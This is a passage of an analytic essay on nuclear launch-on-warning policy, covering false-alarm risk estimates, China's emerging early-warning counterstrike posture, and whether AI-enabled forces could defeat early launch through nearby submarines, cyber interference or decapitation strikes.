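*D* and *q* are connected. The leader's readiness to fire on a real attack deters the enemy, but he has to decide whether to fire without knowing whether the attack is real. Suppose that halving the risk requires the enemy to expect an even chance of an early launch, and that this expectation is accurate. The leader must then fire on half of all real attacks but on no more than one false alarm in a hundred. He has to be at least 50 times as likely to fire on a real attack as on a false alarm, with only minutes to tell them apart, after officers and computers have already failed to identify the false alarm.

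A more cautious enemy makes this requirement easier to meet. If a 5 percent chance of early launch is enough to halve the risk of attack, the leader needs to be only five times as likely to fire on a real attack as on a false alarm. This is the best argument for leaving the policy ambiguous, though it is weaker against an enemy who thinks war is coming anyway.

Experiments on nuclear threats offer some indirect evidence of the same dilemma. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) treats launch-on-warning policies and automated launch systems as ways for leaders to tie their own hands. British members of Parliament and members of the public read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and warned NATO against helping. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than ambiguous ones, and there was some inconsistent evidence that automation made explicit threats even more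 credible or effective. The public, but not the politicians, also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. The experiments tested threats by an aggressor, so they provide little evidence about how well launch on warning would deter a disarming strike.

Montoya and Kemp argue that *D* is close to zero for the United States. They simulated Russian attacks on 400 American silos, assuming that every Russian weapon worked and that no explosion damaged another incoming warhead. About 205 missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

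They add that many of the targets would have disappeared. By their count, an American launch on warning would use 300 of the 400 missiles against Russian missile forces, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, those forces would already have fired, and about 102 surviving American missiles could cover the remaining targets. The comparison is weaker for a smaller attack, since Russia would still have missiles worth striking, but more American missiles would also survive. An enemy who expects retaliation on this scale even if the United States absorbs the attack first has little more to fear from an early launch, while the risk from false alarms stays the same.

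### Published estimates

Several researchers have tried to quantify parts of this risk. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD false-alarm data to study a crisis in which the superpowers were ready to launch on warning. They concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing an alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack.

The result may seem surprisingly high, given how quickly officers dismissed most alarms. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted the earlier model, explain that alarms arrive at random, officers take varying times to resolve them, and the danger comes from an alarm that lasts longer than the leader's decision time. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which long delays are progressively rarer, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y*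 is the average resolution time in minutes.

Suppose that there are 186 alarms a year, one of the yearly totals in the NORAD data, and that officers need two minutes on average to resolve each. A 30-day crisis would bring about 15 alarms. The chance that at least one is still unresolved at the deadline is about 24 percent if officers have eight minutes to decide, and 87 percent if they have four. Wallace and colleagues wanted the superpowers to dismantle weapons with short flight times because small changes in decision time greatly affect this risk.

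Their 50 percent assumes that a crisis is already under way and leaves out the leader's choice, so it is not the probability of war. Barrett and colleagues tried to account for both the likelihood of a crisis and the leader's choice. They built a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how combinations of smaller failures lead to a disaster. In their tree, the disaster is an American or Russian launch in response to a mistaken sign of attack. For that to happen, an alarm must reach the conference at which leaders decide, and they must decide to launch. In a crisis, a lesser alarm that officers cannot resolve in time can also reach that conference. The model includes nuclear terrorism that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, but ordinary false alarms contributed much more risk.

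They took their false-alarm rates from American data for 1977 to 1983, when between 43 and 255 lesser alarms prompted conferences each year. For the yearly chance of a crisis, they used a range from zero to 6 percent, with 2 percent the most likely value. That corresponds to one Cuban Missile Crisis in 50 years. Each crisis lasted between 13 and 30 days. A computer then drew values from these ranges 10,000 times. The June 2013 preprint gives these yearly probabilities for the two countries together:

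| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are too wide to settle the policy question. If the two countries contribute equally to the risk in the first row, each has between a 1-in-10,000 and a roughly 1-in-30 chance of a mistaken launch every year. If a mistaken launch would do as much harm as an attack, launch on warning would have to reduce the yearly chance of an attack by at least that much to be justified. The same reduction could be far more than enough at the low end of the range and far too small at the high end.

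The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median in the first row would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, because leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm. If each secretly took its forces off alert half the time, the median would fall to 0.5 percent. These comparisons still depend on the model's assumptions, but an error that affects every case in the same way may largely cancel out.

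### Trouble with the data

The least certain input is the chance that a leader launches. No leader has done so, and Barrett and colleagues know of only one alarm, the Norwegian rocket, that reached the point of decision. For an event that has never happened, they start by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjust for the number of times it could have happened but did not. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2).

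For a single case, this method gives an estimate of one in three. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, there are no cases, and the estimate rises to one in two. Removing a supposed near miss would then make leaders seem more dangerous, although it would also make such alarms seem rarer. Both estimates mainly reflect the starting assumption that every probability is equally likely, so they provide little evidence about presidents. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the method is better for finding a range than a best estimate.

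Barrett and colleagues' data on serious alarms are also questionable. They used either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year, but Odom's White House note from June 1978 described the third that year, so the model may count too few. It may also overstate how dangerous the conferences were. Barrett and colleagues describe a threat assessment conference as following confirmation by a second sensor, yet no sensor had detected the attacks displayed in November 1979 and June 1980. They also assume that Russian procedures are broadly equivalent to American ones. If Russian leaders would normally wait for explosions before launching, much of the modeled risk on the Russian side would disappear.

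Other estimates are close to 1 percent a year. Martin Hellman, an American engineer, estimated roughly that risk of nuclear deterrence failing from any cause. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds*, applied Bayes' rule to 66 years of history and put the expected probability of nuclear war over that period at more than 50 percent, equivalent to a constant risk of just over 1 percent a year. His calculation covered crises and conventional wars that escalated, as well as false alarms.

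These two results do not confirm each other, even though they match. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, so the results are not independent. They also differ in scope, since Hellman's figure covers every route to nuclear war and the Barrett figure covers only mistaken launches.

The absence of a nuclear war does little to narrow down the risk of a mistaken launch either. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch would rule out a yearly risk above about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With a risk of 1 percent a year, there would still be a 69 percent chance of no mistaken launch in that time. So the record is consistent with a yearly risk of 1 percent, though it fits a risk of 1 in 10,000 even better.

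Near misses could help in estimating the probability of nuclear war if researchers agreed on how close each one came. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled 60 incidents as a first step towards quantifying that probability with their model. But specialists can rate the same incident very differently. The 1995 alarm has been described as the most dangerous moment of the missile age and also rated three out of ten. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), a survey of published assessments, emphasizes that both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war are uncertain. Uncertainty about the consequences also affects the policy test, which depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of war.

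In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman defends the exercise but admits that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to deterrence. He argues that tracing the steps to a disaster can reveal dangers people would otherwise miss. That is a good reason to draw a fault tree, but a much weaker reason to trust the overall probability calculated from it. Barrett and colleagues themselves give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

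### Eight minutes as president

No president has faced a confirmed warning, so some researchers have put other people in that position. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries a president's authentication codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, through one experiment and two controlled observations.

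In a virtual reality simulation, the participant plays the president and soon hears an alarm. In a secure room, a clock counts down from 15 minutes, and an officer from Strategic Command warns that the entire land-based missile force will be lost if the clock reaches zero. Officers then recommend three attacks, the smallest of which would cause five million to 15 million casualties, according to *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022). The largest would kill up to 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. A participant who hesitates hears, "Mr. President, I need your guidance!" The simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes needed to order the launch.

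In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reprint of a December 2021 *Guardian* article, Kütt said that most participants in the simulation had picked an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later interview with Weiner, Riles reports that two-thirds launched, even when they heard about uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Weiner told Riles that participants fell back on learned language and institutional habits, and tried to protect military assets instead of putting human survival first. She and Kütt conclude that a president may not make the rational assessment expected under American nuclear policy.

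If *q* were two-thirds, one serious false alarm a decade would mean about a 7 percent chance of a mistaken launch each year, but the experiment does not justify that calculation. The participants were students and policy professionals who knew that nobody would die and had not spent years in office or taken part in official briefings. Outside the simulation, a false alarm would also have to get past officers, who have so far rejected every American one. The designers also had a clear policy view. They developed the simulation with Global Zero, a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, and the project team's statement in Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* called the risks of current US policy unacceptable. Outsiders will be able to judge the evidence better from the transcripts of the sessions and interviews, which Weiner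 and Kütt (2025) say in *Nuclear Biscuit* they deposited in a public archive for release that December.

The three recommended attacks may have influenced the result. A president can always refuse to launch, but someone under pressure may not think of an option that nobody has mentioned. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment in which Weiner tested this. More people declined to launch when the list included "don't launch". Some of those who switched would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest casualties.

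Other work supports the same conclusion, though it concerns deliberate nuclear use in a conventional war. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked Americans whether to save US troops by bombing Iranian civilians. Some people who rejected a nuclear strike when they had only two choices accepted one that would kill 100,000 civilians when the list also included a strike that would kill two million, which made the smaller one look moderate. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic's group warns against assuming that leaders in a limited war will act predictably or follow a single model of rationality.

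The research is still young. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles published since the Cold War. They saw renewed interest but only limited progress from one-off studies towards a coordinated field. Even so, the effect of listing a refusal is plausible, and acting on it would take almost no effort. Weiner recommends that any briefing on nuclear options present "don't launch" as prominently as the attacks. This might also make a president slower to launch in response to a real attack, but an enemy who never sees the briefing would have little reason to be less deterred.

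## China's move towards launch on warning

For half a century, China planned to ride out a nuclear attack before retaliating, and it is now adding the means to launch on warning. After its first nuclear test in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first and kept its force small. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, a study of Chinese-language sources, estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them for missiles that could not reach the American mainland. Chinese leaders had sized the force against the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities, they judged it sufficient and stopped building.

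China also had little need to act quickly. Cunningham (2024) explains that only the top leaders could authorize nuclear use, and that preventing an unauthorized launch mattered more to them than guaranteeing an authorized one. The command system had to confirm that a nuclear attack had happened and then pass on orders. Separate units held the warheads and the missiles, and crews trained to bring them together after an attack. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, this arrangement could delay retaliation for hours or possibly days. Keeping the warheads and missiles apart also made a mistaken nuclear launch almost impossible.

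### Why waiting came to look risky

Such a force deters only if enough of it survives. The Institute of Chinese Studies' *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* identifies three American advances that threatened the force's survival: more precise weapons, better surveillance and missile defense. These are more dangerous in combination. Suppose China has 100 missiles that can reach the United States, a first strike would destroy 90, and American interceptors can stop five. Five missiles would get through if China rode out the attack, compared with 95 if it launched all 100 before they were hit. The US government says its defenses are not meant for Chinese missiles, but a cautious Chinese planner would have to consider what they could do.

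American statements added to China's worry. Kulacki (2017), in *Chinese Military Strategy*, reports that American strategists told their Chinese counterparts in person that the United States would not rule out a pre-emptive strike at the start of a war. Zhang finds that China came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and that it decided the size of its new force during President Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

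Kulacki's Chinese contacts saw two remedies, and China has since pursued both. The first was to build a much larger force, which they expected to be slow and costly, perhaps requiring new plutonium and nuclear tests. The second was to put the existing force on alert and launch on warning. This would require an early-warning system and possibly better missiles, since one engineer told Kulacki the existing ones were not designed for continuous alert.

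### Squaring early launch with no first use

The clearest Chinese statement on early launch is in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which the military's Academy of Military Science wrote for defense officials and political leaders. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) quotes the passage, which states that China can retaliate, when conditions allow and it is necessary, after "truly ascertaining" that an enemy has launched nuclear missiles at it and before the missiles have "reached their targets and effectively exploded".

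Some of the book's authors later told Kulacki that "can" meant such a launch would be compatible with no first use, not that China had the equipment to do it or planned to. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the same book describes China's approach as striking only after the enemy has struck, so its authors apparently counted an enemy missile launch as a strike.

Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, disagreed. According to Cheng, Fu said that launching on warning would violate no first use and called on every nuclear state to give up the practice. The government has not publicly settled the question. In April 2026 it told other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would counterattack if the country "suffers a nuclear attack", which could mean that missiles are on their way or that they have already hit.

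This argument holds only if the warning is true. If China launched because of a false alarm, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons under either definition and would unintentionally break its no-first-use pledge. The condition of "truly ascertaining" an attack is therefore important, but it does not specify which sensors must confirm the attack or how sure leaders must be.

A 2020 book with the same title leaves out the passage on early launch but calls for missiles that can fire soon after an order. Cheng thinks China may want more readiness without committing to launching before impact. But the omission is weak evidence for this, because the 2020 book came from a different publisher, the National Defense University Press.

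### What China has built

The Chinese term for the new posture is "early warning counterstrike". In the latest account by American officials, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the U.S. Department of Defense judges that China probably made progress towards this capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade.

China launched two more warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the annual estimate by the Federation of American Scientists, says this probably brought the total to five (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Several large radars can then track warheads from thousands of kilometers away. Cheng lists five radar sites,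 from Xinjiang in the far west to Zhejiang on the east coast.

These figures allow a rough version of the earlier time budget. If an American land-based missile takes 30 minutes to reach a Chinese silo, and Chinese crews need the seven minutes that RAND estimated for Minuteman, an alert at minute four would leave 19 minutes for radar confirmation, assessment and a decision. A submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight would leave only four minutes. Cheng quotes Hans Kristensen as expecting Chinese leaders to have a couple of minutes to deliberate.

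The silos are the most visible part of the buildup. Since March 2020 China has been building three fields in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. They are for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. Another 30 new silos are for older liquid-fuel missiles. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the 350 new silos outnumber Russia's and are equal in number to about three-quarters of the American land-based missile force.

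China has also practiced launching quickly. In November 2021, officers running an exercise told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. Chinese reports did not say whether the unit had nuclear or conventional missiles. In December 2024 the military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. The U.S. Department of Defense took this as evidence that China could launch many silo-based missiles rapidly.

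Much of the case for a Chinese launch-on-warning posture depends on inferences from such evidence.

| Evidence | What US officials infer | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 320 desert silos in satellite images | China very likely means the loaded ones for early launch | Silos also force an attacker to use more warheads |
| Satellites that China calls communications craft | They probably carry infrared sensors | China has published little about them |
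| Large radars | They can probably confirm a satellite warning | They could also support missile defense |
| Rapid launches in December 2024 | Crews can fire many silo missiles quickly | The test does not show when leaders would give the order |
| Secret intelligence, possibly | More than 100 silos probably hold missiles | Commercial images show no widespread loading |

The last disagreement may reflect different sources. Korda (2026) suggests in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon may have relied on informants or intercepted communications.

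### What the silos are for

Kristensen and colleagues doubt that a single motive explains the silos. They list protection against a first strike, overcoming missile defenses, a better balance between fixed and mobile missiles, higher readiness and national prestige. In an essay summarized in Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert, gives the more political explanation that Beijing believed apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. Others whom Cheng cites think China wants to deter American intervention in a war over Taiwan. Some US officials think it wants parity, but even 1,500 warheads, the highest recent American projection for 2035, would be less than half the current US stockpile.

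The silos could also help China ride out an attack. An attacker who could not tell which of the 320 silos contained missiles would have to target them all, as with the American shelter plan of 1980. Empty silos would then serve as decoys, and China would not need to launch its missiles early.

These explanations overlap, but a country building silos only for prestige or as decoys would not need infrared satellites or rapid launch drills, while one that wanted to save its silo missiles by launching them in time would need both. China therefore probably wants at least the option of early launch. The satellites and drills do not show that its leaders plan to use that option whenever a warning arrives, and Kristensen and colleagues think China may just as well intend to launch quickly in a crisis, though not necessarily on warning.

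### How much of it works

In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, Logan and Saunders (2025) conclude that China has the three elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: sensors, forces on alert, and a command system fast enough to connect them. They do not think China has shifted to that posture yet.

The best reason to agree with them is that nearly all Chinese warheads are probably still in storage. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 of China's roughly 620 warheads may have been on missiles in January 2026. Some of those 34 may be on submarines, which do not need to launch early. The 100 or more missiles that American officials believe are in the silos might therefore carry no warheads on an ordinary day.

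Analysts say China's alert procedure has four levels of readiness, followed by a preparatory order and then a formal order to launch. Leaders would have to complete most of these steps before an attack to have any chance of firing within minutes.

Corruption has raised further doubts. In early 2024 American intelligence reportedly found that some silo lids did not open properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs. Xi has also removed two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, and may be reluctant to give its officers warheads in peacetime.

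If China loads its warheads only in a crisis, a false alarm outside a crisis could not cause an immediate nuclear launch, which is an advantage over keeping missiles ready all the time. But this concentrates the danger in crises, when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm, and loading the warheads might itself convince Washington that China was preparing to strike. American officials have used this second risk to defend keeping their own missiles on constant alert.

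### What a newcomer has to pay

The Pentagon's 1980 claim that launching early would cost nothing extra was plausible only because the United States had already spent two decades building satellites, radars and fast-launching missiles. China started with much less. Its military theorists endorsed early launch in 2013, and a government white paper called for better early warning in 2015. Ten years later, American officials still described China as trying to achieve an early launch capability.

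There is no public figure for the cost of China's warning system, so outsiders cannot compare it with the cost of survivable forces. But China has expanded those forces alongside the system rather than using it as a cheap substitute for them. While building silos and sensors, it has more than doubled its warheads and added truck-mounted missiles. It is fitting its six missile submarines with longer-range missiles and building more submarines. It has also given some bombers a nuclear role.

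Expanding the force was easier than Kulacki's contacts had expected in 2017. China had enough plutonium left from earlier production to double its stockpile, and Zhang finds that it could use warhead designs completed before it stopped testing in 1996. Going well beyond 1,000 warheads would probably require new material. The choice between a larger force and one that could launch faster was therefore less strict than it had seemed.

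China may also need early launch less than its investment suggests. Kristensen and colleagues argue that an attacker could not destroy every Chinese missile, because China already hides mobile launchers in tunnels across large mountain ranges. Chinese planners seem less confident that enough missiles would survive to get through American defenses.

### An untested warning force

The United States and the Soviet Union discovered many of the flaws in their warning systems through false alarms. China's system is younger and has no public record of comparable failures. In 2024, China also dissolved the force that ran the large radars, so the system's operators have had to work through a reorganization.

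Analysts disagree about whether China will require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Korda thinks China's combination of satellites and radars resembles the American and Russian systems, which require such confirmation. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably lacks a firm rule. They point to Chinese research on merging data from several sensors into a single assessment, and to praise for an official who had removed security measures that slowed command. A merged assessment could hide that only one sensor had detected anything, much as NORAD's displays hid the data from its sensors.

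They acknowledge that a firm judgment is difficult, and their evidence is indirect because technical papers do not show which procedures officers follow. But owning two kinds of sensor also does not prove that leaders would wait for both. Chinese specialists do know the danger of false alarms. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes them in infrared satellites, and a writer in the military's newspaper cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation.

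Advance notice of test launches would remove one source of error if it reached the warning crews. China has an agreement to give such notice with Russia but not with the United States. It did notify Washington before firing an unarmed missile into the Pacific in September 2024, though it had suspended wider arms control talks that April.

### Conventional missiles that look nuclear

In a war over Taiwan, the United States could mistake a conventional Chinese missile attack for a nuclear one. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can reach the American bases on Guam and carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has only about 100 nuclear warheads for these missiles, but American officers who saw one preparing to launch might not know which kind of warhead it carried.

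Chinese officers would have a similar problem with American weapons. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, argues that the pressure to escalate comes more from the American way of fighting than from Chinese doctrine, because continued strikes could make Beijing fear losing its nuclear weapons. An attack on DF-26 bases would threaten both conventional and nuclear missiles. Chinese officials have privately said in the past that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on their nuclear forces, which is another limit on the no-first-use promise.

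Warning satellites would help little against many of these strikes, because cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles and fly less predictable paths. Richter and Tom find that Chinese military writers want to detect cruise missiles and bombers mainly to shoot them down, which suggests that China does not intend to launch nuclear missiles on warning of such an attack.

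The location of the new silos reduces this danger somewhat. All three fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, so Chinese officers would have less reason to fear that an ordinary air campaign was about to destroy the silos. Kristensen and colleagues also suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about its survival, and so less likely to overreact. China's additional missiles and submarines could therefore make it safer for its leaders to wait, even though the new sensors give them the means to launch early.

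## Whether launch on warning would work against an AI-enabled first strike

China's new satellites and silos would work best against missiles that take half an hour to arrive, but a rival with much better AI might attack in other ways. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) gives the fullest published account of such an attack. ("Counterforce" means striking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.) Pimpale considers only whether the attack is technically feasible, not whether a government would want to try it.

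### The scenario

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. Either the United States or China has a large lead in AI. Russia lacks a strong AI industry, so it can only be a target. The leader's AI, which need not be superintelligent, does most programming and much of the engineering, so the leader can design and build military equipment faster and more cheaply than its rivals.

The leader spends the savings on more accurate missiles, satellites that look for submarines and mobile launchers, thousands of ground-based interceptors, and about 100,000 more in orbit. Pimpale thinks these forces could be ready two to five years after the leader gains a sufficient lead. The most feasible version of the strike is a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea.

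His forecast for software may be too slow. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks by itself in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models often finished work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

His forecast for costs is harder to accept. In his shorter article, Pimpale suggests that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, citing the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. If AI made all of that free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, which is only a two- or threefold cut. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper parts and production. Pimpale thinks many parts could become cheaper, such as the star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation. It can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a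 few thousand. A large price drop is plausible for a specialized instrument made in small numbers, but this is weaker evidence about the cost of building and launching 100,000 interceptors.

### Why good aim is not enough

Missiles are already accurate enough to threaten silos without advanced AI. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that the chance of one American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent by 2017.

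Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. If *p* is the chance that one warhead destroys its silo, the number of silos expected to survive is:

200 × (1 − *p*)²

At 9 percent, about 166 survive. At 90 percent, two do.

A slow attack on known silos fails against a state that launches in time, however good the attacker's AI or aim, because the missiles have already left. Pimpale accepts this and says it is vital for the attacker to weaken launch on warning. He considers weakening it the most achievable part of the attacker's scheme and the part that depends least on AI.

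### The ten-minute budget

The simplest way to beat an early launch is to fire from closer in. Pimpale says that submarines near the coast could hit even inland targets within about ten minutes by using depressed trajectories, which are lower and faster than a missile's usual path. With the seven minutes that RAND estimated for Minuteman to launch and climb clear, the sum becomes:

10 − 7 = 3 minutes

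| | Land-based missile, 30 minutes | Nearby submarine, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Last moment for a launch order | Minute 23 | Minute 3 |
| Time left after an alert at minute 4 | 19 minutes | None; the deadline passed a minute earlier |
| Time left if assessment and decision end at minute 15 | 8 minutes | None; the warheads landed five minutes earlier |

China's satellites might alert a command center at minute four, and Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. Faster crews would not change much, because even if they launched within the three minutes that Blair allowed, and the missiles burned for three more, the order would still have to go out by minute four.

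A leader could meet that three-minute deadline only by acting on the first satellite report, without waiting for radar. The alternatives are to let officers or a machine launch without the leader's approval. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) predicts that the states most worried about their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation. Such a short deadline would give them a strong reason to consider it.

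None of this requires AI. McDonnell Douglas calculated similar flight times in 1971. A late-1990s Los Alamos Study Group briefing on the American Trident submarine missile, *The Implications of Trident for START III and Beyond*, warned that Russian silo missiles might already be unable to launch under attack because submarines gave so little warning.

It is less certain that missiles arriving this quickly could destroy silos. Gronlund and Wright calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (1992) that existing submarine missiles could reach bomber bases about 2,000 kilometers away on depressed trajectories, and possibly 3,000. But the flatter path reduces accuracy, and they concluded that hitting hardened targets would require warheads that could maneuver as they came down. CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that Soviet submarine missiles would fly standard trajectories, which take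 longer. A warhead that arrives in ten minutes may therefore not have a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. Pimpale replies that modern missiles are more accurate and more likely to support such flights. AI could help improve their guidance, but the attacker would still need flight tests, which other countries could watch. Gronlund and Wright therefore proposed restricting those tests.

The attacker would also struggle to hit everything at once. If it fires its submarine and land-based missiles at the same moment, the submarine warheads explode at minute ten, but the land-based ones do not arrive until minute 30. Any silo that the submarines missed can still launch until minute 23, so the defender's leaders have 13 minutes after the first explosions, which help confirm the attack. If the attacker fires its land-based missiles 20 minutes earlier so that everything lands together, satellites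 detect the launch and the defender has its full half-hour of warning.

To avoid this choice, the attacker must target nearly every silo from close range. That would take more than the eight or nine submarines that Pimpale says the United States normally has at sea, and each additional submarine near an enemy's coast makes discovery more likely. He considers coordination the plan's greatest uncertainty, because preparations would take months and one leak could prompt the target country to hide its submarines and mobile launchers.

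### An earlier forecast of a disarming strike

In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a computer model to simulate a surprise American attack on Russia. They aimed at least one submarine warhead or low-flying cruise missile at every Russian weapon system, so that Moscow would have almost no warning. The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held when they assumed that American weapons were 20 percent less accurate or only 70 percent reliable, or that Russian silos were 50 percent harder.

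In Lantis, Sauer and colleagues' *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), an exchange of letters about Lieber and Press's work, James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School objected that the pair had assumed their conclusion. By taking it as given that Russia could not launch before the first warheads landed, he argued, they granted the United States a disarming strike "before even beginning the analysis". Lieber and Press did test accuracy and reliability, but those tests did not vary whether Russia fired in time. Their model is therefore poor evidence about launch on warning, though it is good evidence of what American weapons could do to missiles that stayed in their silos.

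The assumption rested largely on a gap in Russia's radar coverage facing the Pacific. Podvig disputed Lieber and Press's account of that gap in *Nuclear primacy again* (2006), and Russia's new radars have since closed it, according to Pimpale. China has changed even more. In 2006 Lieber and Press counted 18 Chinese intercontinental missiles, all in fixed positions and unfueled, and thought it unlikely that China would have a survivable force within a decade. Both countries responded to their weaknesses over many years, whereas Pimpale's attacker would need only two to five years.

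### Interfering with sensors and communications

An attacker could also try to slow the launch by disrupting the sensors or the links that carry warnings and orders, or by undermining leaders' confidence in what they see. AI matters more here than in a submarine attack because much of the work involves software. Pimpale identifies cyberattack as the area where AI research could help the attacker most directly, but also as the hardest to rely on.

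His shorter article cites 2026 evidence from Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that can discover software vulnerabilities. He still thinks it unlikely that an attacker could take over a launch-on-warning system outright. He expects vulnerabilities to be more useful for causing confusion and delay, which might be enough when the leader has only three minutes.

Mythos's results do not show that AI could defeat an isolated military network. Mythos found flaws in software it could study and run, whereas an attacker would have to reach a secret system, understand equipment it had never seen, and remain undetected until the day of the attack. Isolation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet virus got into isolated computers and damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Stuxnet did not have to work in a particular ten minutes while missiles were in flight. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*,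 the introduction to a 2026 roundtable, is also cautious, describing a cyberattack on nuclear command as possible "at least in principle".

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the obstacles to hacking nuclear command networks in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. These networks are probably among a state's best protected, and the American one has more than 150 systems. An attacker would need lasting access, and discovery could itself start a crisis. The attacker also could not test its software on the real network, so it would depend on a simulation built from incomplete knowledge.

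Redundancy makes blocking a launch order much harder. If the order can travel by any of five independent routes, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all five is only 59 percent. Redundancy helps less if the routes share a computer or software, as NORAD's four command posts did in 1980. Keeping in contact with silos is easier than with submarines or trucks, because a state can connect silos with many buried cables at fairly low cost.

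Launching sooner does not help against this kind of interference with sensors and links, because the launch needs them to work immediately. A state that plans to ride out an attack has more time to repair them or find another route. Interference could also provoke the launch it was meant to prevent, as the Pentagon recognized.

### Killing the leaders

An attack on a country's leaders stops launch on warning by preventing the decision to launch. The nuclear powers can probably mount such an attack without AI, although AI might help them locate the leaders. Pimpale estimates that missiles from nearby submarines could reach coastal targets in under five minutes, so a president in a coastal capital might be dead before hearing the evidence.

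Every major nuclear power has some way to pass launch authority to someone else, but outsiders don't know how long that takes. Pimpale estimates the added delay at about ten minutes in one place and more than 30 in another. Even the shorter delay is as long as the entire flight of a submarine-launched missile. American officials also found in 1981 that an attack on command links could prevent a launch.

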